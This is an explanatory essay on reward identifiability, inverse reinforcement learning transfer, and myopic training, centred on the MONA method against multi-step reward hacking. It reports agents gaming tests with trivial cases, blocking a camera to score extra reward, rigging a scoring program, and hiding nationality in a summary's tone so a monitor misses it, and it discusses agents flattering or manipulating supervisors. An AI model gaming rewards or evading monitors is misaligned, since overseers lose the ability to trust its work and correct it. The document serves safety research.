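Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this problem for rewards that may depend on the next state. If an action in some state has different transition probabilities in two environments, then some reward function reproduces every action value in the old environment and gives that action any chosen average reward in the new one. For example, a reward of 10 when investing ends the process has no effect in the original problem, where investing never ends it, but raises the average reward for Invest to 8 in change A. They conclude that data revealing at most a Q-function cannot guarantee transfer to a new environment.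 The result is a worst case, and it relies on letting the reward depend on the next state.

### Rewards separated from the dynamics

Researchers often infer a reward from an expert's behavior, instead of copying the behavior, because they hope to use the reward in a different environment. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) found that a straightforward method of this kind learns a folded reward, and proposed a way to unfold it.

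Their method, AIRL, trains two programs against each other. A policy tries to imitate the expert, and a discriminator estimates the probability that a given step came from the expert instead of the policy:

D = exp f(s,a) / [exp f(s,a) + π(a|s)]

The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f(s,a) − log π(a|s). Once the policy matches the expert, the discriminator does no better than chance, so D is 1/2 everywhere and f(s,a) equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. In the maximum entropy model that Fu and colleagues use, this is the expert's advantage function. They call it a heavily "entangled" reward, because each action's reward depends on what was optimal in the training environment.

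To separate the two parts, they restrict f to the form

f(s,s') = g(s) + γh(s') − h(s)

If the environment is deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, g recovers the true reward and h recovers V*, each up to a constant. The researcher then discards h and trains a new policy on g in the new environment.

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" for a set of environments if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward in all of them. They assume that the true reward depends only on the state, and prove that a learned reward that is disentangled for every environment must also depend only on the state. Conversely, a state-only reward that explains the expert's policy in one environment is disentangled for all environments if the states of that one environment are sufficiently connected. This means that a chain of links must join every pair of states, where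 two states are linked if some state can lead to either in one step. The Start/Later problem fails both conditions, since its rewards depend on actions and nothing leads back to Start.

The paper's argument against shaped rewards is narrower than it may appear. Its example is a reward for a state and action with the next state from the old environment built in, like the A* table, rather than one calculated from the actual next state.

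The AIRL experiments tested transfer in three settings. The simplest used random problems with 16 states and four actions. The version of AIRL whose reward depended only on the state recovered the true reward and led to optimal behavior under new transition probabilities. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped advantage, and the policy trained on it was only slightly better than acting at random.

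In the next test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The way around the wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. Only the state-only version of AIRL consistently reached the goal, while the rewards that depended on actions encouraged the agent to follow its old path into the wall.

The hardest test changed the agent's body. After learning a reward from a four-legged robot running forwards in simulation, the researchers shrank and disabled its two front legs. The average scores over five runs were:

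| Method | Score with disabled legs |
|---|---|
| New policy trained on the true reward | 315.5 |
| New policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward | 130.3 |
| Old policy learned by imitation (GAIL) | −58.8 |

The robot learned to turn around and crawl with its hind legs, which the expert had never done. Still, it reached only about 40% of the score possible with the true reward. Another inverse reinforcement learning method, GAN-GCL, scored about −44, but this is weak evidence about transfer because the method had also done poorly on the original task.

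Restricting the reward to states can lower performance when the environment doesn't change. On Half-Cheetah, a standard running task, state-only AIRL scored 892, while the version whose reward could also use actions scored 1,840. A researcher therefore has to decide in advance whether transfer matters more than imitating the expert closely.

Later work has looked for less restrictive conditions and more reliable training. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines which environments and policy-training algorithms allow AIRL to recover a disentangled reward, and reports better results from a hybrid of two algorithms. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) adds a penalty intended to make the reward hold across varied demonstrations. On five simulated robot tasks with altered dynamics, agents trained on these rewards outperformed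 agents trained on rewards learned without the penalty.

### Which predictions survive an unidentified reward

Economists face the same problem when they predict how people will respond to a new policy. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax has varied little, past data don't directly show what a much lower tax would do. In 2022, Gillingham and coauthors estimated car owners' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate alternatives. Such a prediction, called a counterfactual, may be unreliable if several sets of preferences explain the same choices.

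Some predictions survive this ambiguity. Take the earlier logit example, in which agents invest six times out of seven and collect nine times out of ten, and suppose the researchers assume that γ is 0.9 but don't know what Collect pays. If it pays 3, Invest itself pays about 0, as before. If it pays 0, the data imply rewards of 2.70 for Invest and −2.29 for Wait. Both explanations fit the data exactly, as does the earlier one with γ = 0. The three predict the following shares of agents investing:

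| Change | γ = 0.9, Collect pays 3 | γ = 0.9, Collect pays 0 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 86% | 86% |
| Collect pays 1 more | 94% | 94% | 86% |
| Wait is no longer available | 85% | 85% | 86% |
| Collect pays 50% more | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Invest reaches Later with probability 0.2 | 39% | 85% | 86% |

The two explanations with γ = 0.9 make the same predictions when collecting earns a fixed bonus and when an action is removed. Their predictions differ for a percentage increase, because 50% of 0 is still 0, and for the new transition probabilities in change A. The zero-discount explanation predicts 86% every time, because none of these changes affects the immediate reward for Take or Invest.

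Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, work out which predictions are safe for a known discount factor. Let u_a be the list of rewards for action a in every state, P_a the matrix of its transition probabilities, and J any reference action. The rewards that fit the data satisfy

u_a = M_a u_J + b_a, where M_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

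The researcher can calculate M_a and b_a from the data, but u_J could be anything. A prediction is safe if u_J cancels out of it.

Suppose a policy adds known amounts d_a and d_J to the rewards. The new choice probabilities must satisfy the same equation, which gives

new b_a = old b_a + d_a − M_a d_J

The unknown u_J has cancelled, and the new b_a determines the new choices. If the policy changes the transitions instead, M_a changes too:

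new b_a = old b_a + (old M_a − new M_a) u_J

Now the prediction generally depends on u_J. With γ = 0, every M_a is the identity matrix, so this difference is always 0. A model without foresight therefore makes the definite prediction that changing the transitions never affects behavior, but only because it assumes that people don't care what happens next.

The ambiguity about which reward explains an agent's choices depends on the environment. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels* (Arcidiacono and Miller, 2013) gives a formula for converting between rewards that fit the same choices. The formula uses the transition probabilities and γ, so rewards that are equivalent in one environment need not be equivalent in another.

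The assumptions researchers make to settle on one set of rewards can have large effects. In models of firms entering and leaving a market, they often assume that a firm gets nothing for its assets when it leaves, which is like assuming that Collect has a reward of 0. If firms do get something, the model omits part of the return to entering, so it fits the observed entry by underestimating the cost of entry, and may even make that cost negative. In a numerical example by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, such a model can predict the wrong direction for the effect of a subsidy that cuts entry costs by a percentage.

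Kalouptsidi and colleagues find a similar problem in data on US farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model assumed that some of the costs of switching land use were zero. They reject this assumption, using land prices as additional evidence. Their corrected model and the earlier one predict the same long-run response to higher crop returns, but opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, which a fertilizer tax might cause.

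A correct restriction on the form of the reward can make more predictions safe. But a safe prediction of behavior doesn't guarantee a safe prediction of welfare, which policymakers often care about more.

When the data don't determine a single answer, a researcher can calculate the range of possible answers. *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 2007 study of export subsidies, which had found that subsidizing export revenue gave the highest net returns and subsidizing entry costs the lowest. The ranking holds under weaker assumptions than the original ones, but if the value of a firm's assets on leaving the export market can vary with its circumstances, subsidizing entry costs could be the best option. A supplement extends the method to cases where the discount factor is unknown, which is useful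 because, as Hao and colleagues note, assuming too much patience can significantly change a predicted policy effect.

### Learning from more than one environment

Researchers can also use a change that makes the predictions disagree to find out which explanation is right. In change A, about 39% of the agents would invest if the true reward for Collect is 3, and about 85% would if it is 0.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) uses this idea to choose which environments an expert should demonstrate a task in. The method tries each available environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one expected to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

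One experiment used 100 demonstrations in sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions, then tested what was learned in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss of return in the new environments, multiplied by 100. In the "evenly varied" sets, the environments all differed from one another by a similar amount.

| What the method learned, and where | Evenly varied set | Unevenly varied set |
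|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen for information from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy of the expert's policy, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward transferred slightly worse than a copy of the expert's behavior. Learning a reward did better only when the demonstrations came from several environments. Choosing those environments carefully made little difference when they were evenly varied, but much more when they were not.

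The most informative environments were sometimes ones where the expert could not succeed. From a set of 100 random mazes, the method often chose ones with every goal blocked off. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that it had no preference among the open cells.

Villin and colleagues prove that the loss in the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. A new environment can add a further loss that no number of demonstrations removes, because behavior there may depend on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. Their guarantees assume a finite set of small environments, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an expert whose degree of randomness is known. Other recent methods need only one source environment but have different requirements. Villin and colleagues cite a 2026 result by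 Guang-Yuan Hao and coauthors that guarantees transfer to a particular new environment if the original data cover the situations the agent will meet there.

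## Who computes the long-run value, and what that does to the agent's incentives

Whoever supplies Q* as the reward for an agent with γ = 0 must first solve the original problem. If the agent were trained on the original rewards, its training would do that work.

The difference is large in a game like Go. To train a far-sighted program, a supervisor only has to recognize a win, because training works out which moves led to it. To train a program with γ = 0, the supervisor has to score each move by how much it helps to win, which requires judging moves about as well as the finished program should. The same difficulty arises when an agent sends an email whose effect isn't clear yet. In far-sighted training, the supervisor can give a reward of 0 for the email and a positive or negative reward when the reply arrives. An agent with γ = 0 ignores that later reward when it decides what to send,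 so the supervisor has to estimate the email's value before the reply arrives.

AI safety researchers use "approval" to mean a supervisor's score for an action, based on how well the supervisor expects the action to turn out. They call training myopic if it reinforces each action only through the feedback for that step. Myopic training on approval requires someone to predict outcomes, which other methods can sometimes avoid by waiting to see what happens. For plans that take decades, nobody can wait that long, so any method requires a prediction.

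### The argument that γ = 0 restricts nothing

If a supervisor can fold any long-run goal into the reward, it is hard to see how a discount factor of 0 could make an agent safer. The argument has three premises:

1. A supervisor can turn any goal about long-run outcomes into a score for each action, by calculating the action's expected long-run value.
2. With these scores and γ = 0, the same policies are optimal as in the original far-sighted problem.
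3. To choose well in unfamiliar situations, both agents have to work out where their actions lead, so both kinds of training favor the same reasoning.

If all three are true, γ = 0 by itself rules out neither the behavior nor the reasoning of a far-sighted agent.

In 2019, researchers discussed agents whose goals concern only their own output, such as making an accurate prediction, and not the output's effects on the world. One objection was that a goal about the world becomes a goal about outputs once someone assigns each output its expected value. The reply was to require a score that does not depend on the output's consequences. A score for how closely a translation matches a reference translation meets this requirement, but Q* does not. An agent can maximize either score with γ = 0, so its safety would have to come from how the supervisor calculates the score.

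The second premise is the result proved earlier for Q*. The third is exact for Q-learning, where an agent trained on the original rewards ends up with the same table of action values as one with Q* as its reward and γ = 0. For other methods, it is a claim about what training encourages. *Non-myopia stories*, a 2023 essay, credits the point to the AI researcher Richard Ngo and illustrates it with an AI that adds one feature to a company's software in each training episode. A programmer scores each feature by guessing how many users it will attract. An AI that learns to simulate the feature's release and count the resulting users will tend to match the programmer's guesses, so training reinforces planning for user growth even though no reward depends on what happens after the episode.

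In the comments on *Non-myopia stories*, one reader objects that training only reinforces behavior that earned rewards in the past, and that this behavior could be habits with no planning behind them. Another replies that an agent that plans can adapt to a new situation before experiencing the results, so training should favor planning. The objection may well be right for some agents, but it applies equally to far-sighted training, so it doesn't show that γ = 0 makes a difference.

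An agent trained on approval is equivalent to some far-sighted maximizer, because any table of scores, even a random one, is the Q* of some far-sighted problem. Far-sighted maximizers often have reasons to gain power and resources, but the equivalence doesn't imply that the agent trained on approval does too. An agent with random scores is also equivalent to a far-sighted maximizer, and there is no reason to expect it to seek power. Even if most reward functions favor seeking power, and every policy is optimal for some reward function, most policies may not seek power. To predict what an agent trained on approval will do, we need to know how its supervisor arrives at the scores.

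### When the agent can influence its rewards

The argument also assumes that the agent can't influence the process that produces its rewards. Suppose the Start/Later problem has a third action in Start, Rig, which gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the agent can trick the scoring program into recording a reward of 10. An agent that uses the recorded rewards with γ = 0.9 chooses Rig, which is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, over Invest, which is worth 2.7. A supervisor who sees no use in rigging gives it a score of 0. An agent that uses this supervisor's scores with γ = 0 chooses Invest, because the 10 comes one step too late to affect its choice.

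A supervisor who doesn't see what good rigging would do will give it a low score, even without recognizing it as cheating. But if the supervisor calculates Q* from the recorded rewards, Rig gets a score of 9, and the agent with γ = 0 chooses it as well.

A discount factor of 0 doesn't protect against tampering that raises reward immediately. *Open Problems with Myopia* notes that an agent that maximizes its current approval has an incentive to alter the supervisor's brain chemistry. One proposed remedy is to have the supervisor judge the action in a state of mind that the action hasn't affected. This can't be fully achieved, since the supervisor has to learn something about an action to judge it.

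Skeptics of myopic training doubt that its protection against delayed tampering is worth much. An agent is unlikely to rewrite its own training code by accident, especially if developers take basic precautions. If it does rewrite the code, it probably already intended to, and developers should have prevented that intention from forming. Manipulating people is a more plausible problem because it can start small. An agent that happens to flatter its supervisor gets a slightly higher score, and training reinforces the flattery.

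Ngo's example, which *Open Problems with Myopia* adapts, is an agent that writes a novel containing pro-AI propaganda. Suppose the agent writes one paragraph at a time, so no single paragraph can persuade anyone. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. A detailed enough prediction includes the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor to give the first paragraph a higher score. A vaguer prediction avoids this but limits what the agent can learn. For example, a supervisor who can't foresee the details of a rocket's design can't approve of making particular bolts months before the rocket needs them.

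Myopic training would still help if manipulation depended on finer details than useful work does. The supervisor could then predict enough to guide the work without reproducing the manipulation. Neither side has tested this, but skeptics expect useful work to depend more on fine details. For example, a rocket with one wrong part may explode, while propaganda can work even if some of its sentences are weak.

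### Errors in approval and errors in reward

Supporters of myopic training mainly argue that a small error in a reward function can encourage catastrophic behavior, while a small error in approval rarely does. In one well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each action would not have approved of the circling.

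This defense has to depend on which errors people actually make, or on how large they tend to be, because errors of the same maximum size give the same bound for both agents. If a reward function is off by at most δ for every action, the return of any policy is off by at most δ/(1 − γ), so a far-sighted agent loses at most 2δ/(1 − γ). The same bound holds for a greedy agent whose estimates of Q* are off by at most δ.

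Skeptics answer that people will make similar errors in both cases. Suppose a designer rewards an agent for collecting berries, and the agent acquires more and more land and machinery to do so. A supervisor who approves of actions to the extent that they lead to more berries will approve of this too. Supporters reply that the supervisor would notice and disapprove if the agent started to take over the world. Skeptics respond that a supervisor who can notice this can also penalize it in far-sighted training.

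Supporters also argue that a dangerous plan is less likely to get through because it would need approval at many separate steps. But the judgments aren't independent. If the supervisor asks the same question about every action, such as whether it will lead to more berries, one mistaken belief about berries affects all the scores. The number of wrong scores is therefore a poor measure of how serious the underlying mistake is.

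Supporters and skeptics of myopic training disagree mainly about whether people can judge actions without predicting their outcomes. Supporters think they can. For example, most people reject killing one patient to save five others with the patient's organs, probably without comparing outcomes. Skeptics think a supervisor who wants an agent to find new strategies has to predict outcomes. Supporters also assume the supervisor is more capable than the agent, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Otherwise, they don't expect myopic training to have much of an advantage.

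### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

Both sides largely agree that myopic training need not produce an agent that reasons myopically. The discount factor affects which actions training reinforces, but doesn't determine what the agent thinks about before it acts or what goals it develops. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger hope that the way an agent reasons can make it safe, but write that nobody has yet defined myopic reasoning precisely.

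Imitation may offer a way to connect the two. Imitation training penalizes the agent's output for differing from what a trusted supervisor would have produced. The supervisor may plan far ahead, but nobody scores the agent's output by its consequences, so the agent gains nothing from manipulation that the supervisor wouldn't engage in. An agent that imitates a planner differs from one that shares the planner's goal, because the imitator copies the planner's odd habits too. However, to imitate a planner well, an agent probably has to reason about how the planner would pursue its goal. If copying the supervisor and adopting the supervisor's goal give the same outputs during training, it isn't clear why training would lead the agent to copy.

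Even an agent that cares only about its current reward may avoid actions that reduce later reward. The button described earlier gives +1 now and −10 in the next episode. Xu and Hubinger imagine an agent that expects its predecessor to have reasoned exactly as it does. It concludes that its predecessor made the same choice it makes, so its total is 1 − 10 = −9 if it presses and 0 if it refrains. The agent therefore refrains, although its choice can't change what its predecessor did. In another version, the button takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that doesn't know which step it is in refrains if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is already past step 1,000.

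Myopic training works against this kind of reasoning, since pressing always earns 1 more in the current episode. *Non-myopia stories* adds that this can fail if developers also select among agents. In its example, 100 agents each collect stamps for a daily reward. The learning algorithm is myopic, but every 50 days the developers replace the 50 worst agents with copies of the 50 best. An agent that gives up a few stamps today to get more next week can survive this selection, even though the daily rewards discourage that trade. Choosing among training runs by their long-term results could have the same effect.

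### What MONA removes

Researchers at Google DeepMind built *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval") to prevent multi-step reward hacking by training agents on predicted approval. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. It is multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, such as rigging the scoring program and then collecting the 10.

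In each state, the agent maximizes

immediate reward + approval

and training ignores all later rewards. If the approval is the expected optimal value of the next state, discounted by γ, the sum is Q*, so the agent acts optimally. The approval can also come from the values of an expert who makes mistakes, and the agent then does at least as well as the expert from every state. For example, let the expert choose Take in Start and Wait in Later. The expert's value for Later is 0, so the agent also chooses Take in Start. In Later, though, Collect scores 3 and Wait scores 0, so the agent collects. It has improved on the expert by one step but hasn't found the best plan, which is to invest and then collect.

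The central theorem uses a causal influence diagram, a graph in which arrows show how the agent's action affects states and rewards. According to an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, an agent has an incentive to control something if and only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that it maximizes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action affects the next state, which affects the state after that, and so on. All the later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control all the later states and rewards. With MONA, only the current rewards count, so the agent has no incentive to control anything after the current step.

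The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the supervisor, with misleading explanations if necessary. The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states. If the supervisor waits to see what happens before scoring the action, the action can affect its score through those later states, and the agent again has an incentive to control them.

The theorem describes what training rewards, so it does not guarantee that the agent never carries out a multi-step hack. An agent that reaches the rigged state by chance will still take the reward of 10, because it is immediate there. A shorter horizon can also raise the return. In one example, an agent that looks one step ahead gets a total reward of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead gets −91.

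### Three tests

The researchers tested MONA in three environments that they designed to make reward hacking possible and easy to measure. In two of them, the agent was a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps. There, ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA used the same feedback. The only difference was that ordinary training let the second step's reward influence what the agent learned to do in the first.

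In the first environment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was often repeating one trivial test ten times. When a problem asked for a sorting program, the agent tested it only on a list that was already sorted, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. It scored higher than the MONA agent on its own tests but lower on high-quality tests the researchers had kept back. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

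To leave room for improvement, the researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. This makes the experiment less natural, but both agents received the same instructions.

In the second environment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. The researchers invented the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best average score without using nationality is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent came close to this score. The ordinary agent exceeded it by writing more negative summaries for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application,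 the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed.

A monitor penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality, but it almost never flagged either agent's summaries. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, and the results barely changed. They think the model tended to avoid the subject before this training. The loan experiment is therefore good evidence for the effect of a short horizon, but it shows little about the value of approval.

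The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a 4 × 4 grid where the agent gets a reward of 1 for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can block the camera with a box and then push in both. The researchers derived the approval from the values of a policy that already performed the task as intended. When they trained neural networks, the ordinary agent learned to block the camera, while the MONA agent learned to push in one box.

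In another Camera Dropbox experiment, MONA training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behavior. This is evidence that MONA's success doesn't depend on the agent never discovering the hack. But the supervisor had a complete solution to the intended task, which designers usually lack.

### How good the approval has to be

The researchers added random errors to the approval in Camera Dropbox and varied how many steps ahead the agent optimized. With accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended when looking only one step ahead. As approval became less accurate, the agent performed the task less reliably and often needed a longer horizon to succeed. A horizon that was too long led it to block the camera. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without reward hacking.

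Without any approval, the agent had to look further ahead to solve the task, and it avoided reward hacking better than an agent with very inaccurate approval. The short horizon therefore limits multi-step hacking, while the approval guides the agent toward what to do instead.

The safe range of horizons depends on how hard the hack is. In a version with four semi-transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera, depending on the setting. The more boxes it needed, the further it could look ahead without learning to hack. A developer who doesn't know what hacks are available can't calculate this range in advance, so they have to choose a cautious horizon.

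Developers also have to decide what counts as a step. If a single step is long enough to contain a whole dangerous plan, looking only one step ahead provides no protection. In the programming environment, an agent could write code that listed the expected answer to each test. This hack fits within the second step. The researchers sometimes saw it happen, though a penalty for long code kept it from increasing the agent's reward.

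### Predicted and observed outcomes

In the loan environment, the researchers also tried a seemingly reasonable source of approval. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which made the loan decision, and used the reward for that decision as approval for the summary. Although the agent still optimized only one step, it learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, because the frozen model responded to the tone and made more decisions that matched the data.

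Only the source of the approval had changed, and the discount factor was the same. A supervisor who reads the summary and predicts its usefulness has no reason to reward an unexplained negative tone, but one who measures the result rewards the tone because it works, whether or not anyone understands why. Likewise, a supervisor who scores an email after seeing the reply will give a high score to a manipulative email that gets the desired reply.

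*MONA* lists six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

| How the supervisor arrives at the approval | Plans that can earn approval |
|---|---|
| Predicts how the supervisor would finish the task after this action | Plans the supervisor could carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Plans whose value the supervisor can see |
| Asks a prediction market or a research team | Plans these forecasters understand, including hacks the supervisor would miss |
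| Finishes the task in a simulation and measures the result | Hacks the supervisor might complete without noticing |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation and measures the result | Any hack that works in the simulation |
| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and measures the result | The same plans as in ordinary reinforcement learning |

In the Start/Later problem, a supervisor who relies on their own prediction gives Rig a score of 0. Traders in a prediction market might realize that rigging leads to a recorded reward of 10 and value Rig at 9, without telling the supervisor that the reward is fraudulent. A supervisor who watches the agent rig the program and collect the 10 also gives Rig a score of 9.

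This distinction rules out step rewards based on a language model's measured success rates. These rewards can estimate long-run value accurately, which may be all a developer wants in mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. When the final score is unreliable, that accuracy becomes a problem, because the agent is rewarded for any trick that raises the score.

An agent trained on predicted approval would miss the hidden 10 even if it were a real benefit that the supervisor had failed to foresee. The researchers compare such a benefit to a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a mistake and later recognized as brilliant. They say that MONA would be unlikely to find such a move. An agent can still surpass its supervisor by finding good plans that the supervisor can evaluate but wouldn't have thought of, or by carrying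 out plans faster.

### Follow-ups and criticisms

Camera Dropbox used approval from a perfect supervisor, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to replace it with a learned one. Heath trained one simple model to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behavior and another to predict whether it would lead to reward hacking. The difference between the two predictions served as approval. The table compares Heath's best result with earlier results that the MONA researchers had released:

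| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is weak evidence about safety, as Heath acknowledges, because an agent that fails at most tasks has few opportunities to hack. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had a single run. With longer training, it might learn the task, the hack or neither. The learned supervisor also needed examples of reward hacking to learn from, whereas MONA is supposed to work when nobody can recognize the hacks.

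In the comments on the *MONA* blog post, a reader asks whether agents would learn actions that impress the supervisor but accomplish nothing. Rohin Shah, who helped develop the method, replies that weak agents are unlikely to deceive the supervisor and that many ordinary mistakes would correct themselves. If a supervisor wrongly approves of clicking on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, the supervisor should next approve of going back. Shah would also let the supervisor see the immediate result of each action, which should prevent many such mistakes. The supervisor would then rely slightly less on prediction, but still wouldn't see the later outcomes that a multi-step hack depends on.

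Another reader asks why developers wouldn't let the supervisor choose the actions. The researchers answer that the MONA agents improved during training in both language-model environments, which a frozen model choosing the actions would not have done. The comparison is weaker in the programming environment because only the agent had instructions to perform badly. The researchers still expect the advantage to hold, since checking whether a test is correct is easier than writing good code. A direct comparison with a supervisor that chooses the actions would be more convincing.

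It is also unclear when a developer would use MONA. Developers who notice long-term reward hacking can shorten the horizon or correct the reward, while those who can't see it need some other reason to accept an agent that appears to perform worse. In 2025, the MONA researchers recommended monitoring current systems and correcting problems as they appeared. They saw MONA as a method for more capable systems, or for cases where even a low rate of hidden failures would be unacceptable. In those cases, a lower measured reward doesn't necessarily mean worse performance. In the programming environment, the agent with the lower measured reward wrote the better code, but the researchers could tell only because they had reliable tests that they hadn't used in training.
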